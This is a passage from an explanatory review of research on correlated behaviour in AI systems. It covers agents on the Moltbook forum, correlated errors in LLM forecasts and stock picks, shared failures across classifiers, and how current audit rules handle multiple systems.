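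Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run against which to check the method, and relied on the restart instead. Owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li infers that human-run accounts returned first. But the share of autonomous accounts over the first few days was unusually high, at 47.9%, which Li attributes to scheduled agents returning before people did. These two explanations contradict each other, though both figures could be correct.

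Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial dataset, almost all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator ran them with a script. The six themes that made Moltbook famous included claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. None of the six started with an account that posted on a clearly regular schedule.

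Human steering can distort measurements of conformity in either direction. A person who dictates an agent's posts may ignore what other agents write, so the agent will seem hard to influence. One person who runs many accounts can make them seem to agree.

### Why agents that conform in experiments barely adapted

In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, groups of 50 agents became unanimous without being told to agree, but agents on Moltbook hardly changed what they wrote about. The difference in task may explain much of this contrast. Agents in the experiments chose between two options and could see everyone's choices, while an agent on Moltbook sees a small part of the forum and can change the subject. The experiments also measured the next answer, whereas Li, Li and Zhou measured later posts on Moltbook.

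Memory may matter too, because an earlier discussion can't affect what an agent writes if the agent's prompt contains no trace of it. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook agents keep no lasting memory between sessions. But in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents that kept one continuous session, with summaries replacing the oldest parts.

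Instructions also have a strong effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated six changes to Moltbook's instruction files using archived copies. Firm rules, such as limits on how often agents could post, changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. This is some of the best causal evidence from the forum because the dates are known, although each change applied to every agent, so there was no comparison group.

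Wilson and colleagues tested instructions more directly by placing 13 agents with known settings on Moltbook for a week. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words across personality files on the same model, and from 92 to 216 words across five models with the default personality. This comparison favours the personality files, because the researchers designed them to be extreme and told one agent to speak rarely. They ran only one agent per setting, and measured style and choice of community rather than whether an agent adopted others' views.

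Feng and colleagues found that only 5.8% of posts clearly matched the agent's public profile, when 5% would do so by chance. This seems to conflict with the results of Wilson and colleagues, but they varied the agent's private file, which need not match its profile, so an agent can follow its instructions closely and still ignore its profile.

Li, Li and Zhou suggest that an agent's behaviour on Moltbook comes from its model or initial prompt. This is plausible, but they couldn't see either one. The evidence fits a simple account: agents respond strongly to the text in front of them and weakly to text they can no longer see. If so, Moltbook offers little reassurance about agents working together on one task, because those agents repeatedly read one another's answers to the same question. To test this account, researchers could run identical agents on the forum and randomly vary which posts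 each one sees and remembers.

### Forecasts of real events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

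Spiro puts the three models at about 1.3 effective forecasters, but the standard formula gives

$$\frac{3}{1+2\times0.77}\approx1.2.$$

Either way, averaging the three is little better than using one. However, a high correlation doesn't have to come from shared bias. Suppose two forecasters always say 50%, give or take a random ten points, about events that happen half the time. Both will be far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96, even though their deviations from 50% are unrelated. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from other research. A fairer comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

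The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, so an average of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. The models made their forecasts in 2025 and may have already learned some outcomes in training, but excluding 154 questions on which all three were right and extremely confident left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

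Spiro then tested whether the models' bias had passed to people. On 179 questions open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecasts from before November with those from February 2023 onwards. Adjusted for movement towards the true outcome, the crowd's forecasts had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the effect could be zero.

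This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Only a few months had passed since ChatGPT's launch, and the AI forecasts came from later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters are also more experienced than most people who ask a chatbot about the future.

The bias may instead have passed from people to models. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd tended to overestimate on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Both correlations come from only five topics, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The earlier correlation is consistent with models having learned human biases from their training text, but doesn't establish that they did.

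### Daily stock picks

Zhang (*Unanimously Bullish*, 2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. A "buy" counted as right if the stock rose over the next 20 entries in Zhang's records (about a month of trading), and a "sell" if it fell. Zhang calls the signals live because the system recorded nearly all of them on the day, before the result was known. But the paper reports no orders placed with a broker, and Zhang calculated the profits and losses from the recorded signals and prices.

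All three models gave a "buy" or "sell" on the same stock and day in 177 cases with a known result. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the average model and an expected 64.9% if three such models had erred independently. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

The models agreed so often because nearly all their recommendations were "buy". They were unanimous in 158 of the 161 cases that Zhang could classify by whether the market had recently risen or fallen, and 155 of those were unanimous buys. Three models that always recommend buying will be right or wrong together, and their accuracy will mostly reflect how often stocks rise, which was 53% of the time in calm markets and 62% after a fall. The unanimous buys were right seven to nine percentage points more often than that, before any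 adjustment for risk.

Zhang's selection of cases also makes the models look more alike than they were. Claude gave 1,109 signals, DeepSeek 746 and Gemini 685, but all three gave a signal on the same stock and day only 189 times. Zhang didn't count "hold" as a signal, so the comparison leaves out cases with two "buy" outputs and one "hold". "Sell" made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's signals, compared with 1.8% of Claude's.

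The 177 cases contain less information than 177 independent cases would, because technology stocks tend to rise and fall together and the month-long periods overlap. The five-point shortfall therefore works better as an illustration of the harm correlation can do than as an estimate of what a different set of models would have gained.

### People whom every system fails

When an AI system makes a decision about someone, it matters to that person whether another system would have decided differently. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied this in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), using commercial classifiers that predate today's agents. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they counted the cases that every available system got wrong, and consistently found more than they would expect if the systems' errors were independent.

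They also found that improving one system mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly, and rarely helped those whom every system misclassified. In medical imaging, they found racial disparities in the models' outcomes but not in those of human experts.

Some shared failures result from a blurred image or a wrong label rather than a flaw the systems share. The tests also used research datasets, so they show what commercial systems would do with the same inputs, but not how many people were refused a job or a loan. To measure that, an auditor would have to link several companies' decisions about the same applicants, and companies seldom share such records. Kim and colleagues' hiring study used real résumés but simulated the firms.

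### What auditors have to check

Major rules on automated decisions mostly apply to one system at a time. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test an automated hiring tool for bias within the year before they use it. The auditor must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. An audit can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, but the law doesn't require auditors to check whether different tools reject the same applicants.

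The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must examine their data for bias and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess risks that could spread widely through the economy, and these could include the risk of many companies relying on one model. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often competing systems make the same mistakes.

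In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of using models. They told banks to assess those risks across all their models together, including the risk that several would fail at once because they shared data, assumptions or methods. The guidance covered correlated errors within a bank, but not whether several banks' models would turn down the same borrower.
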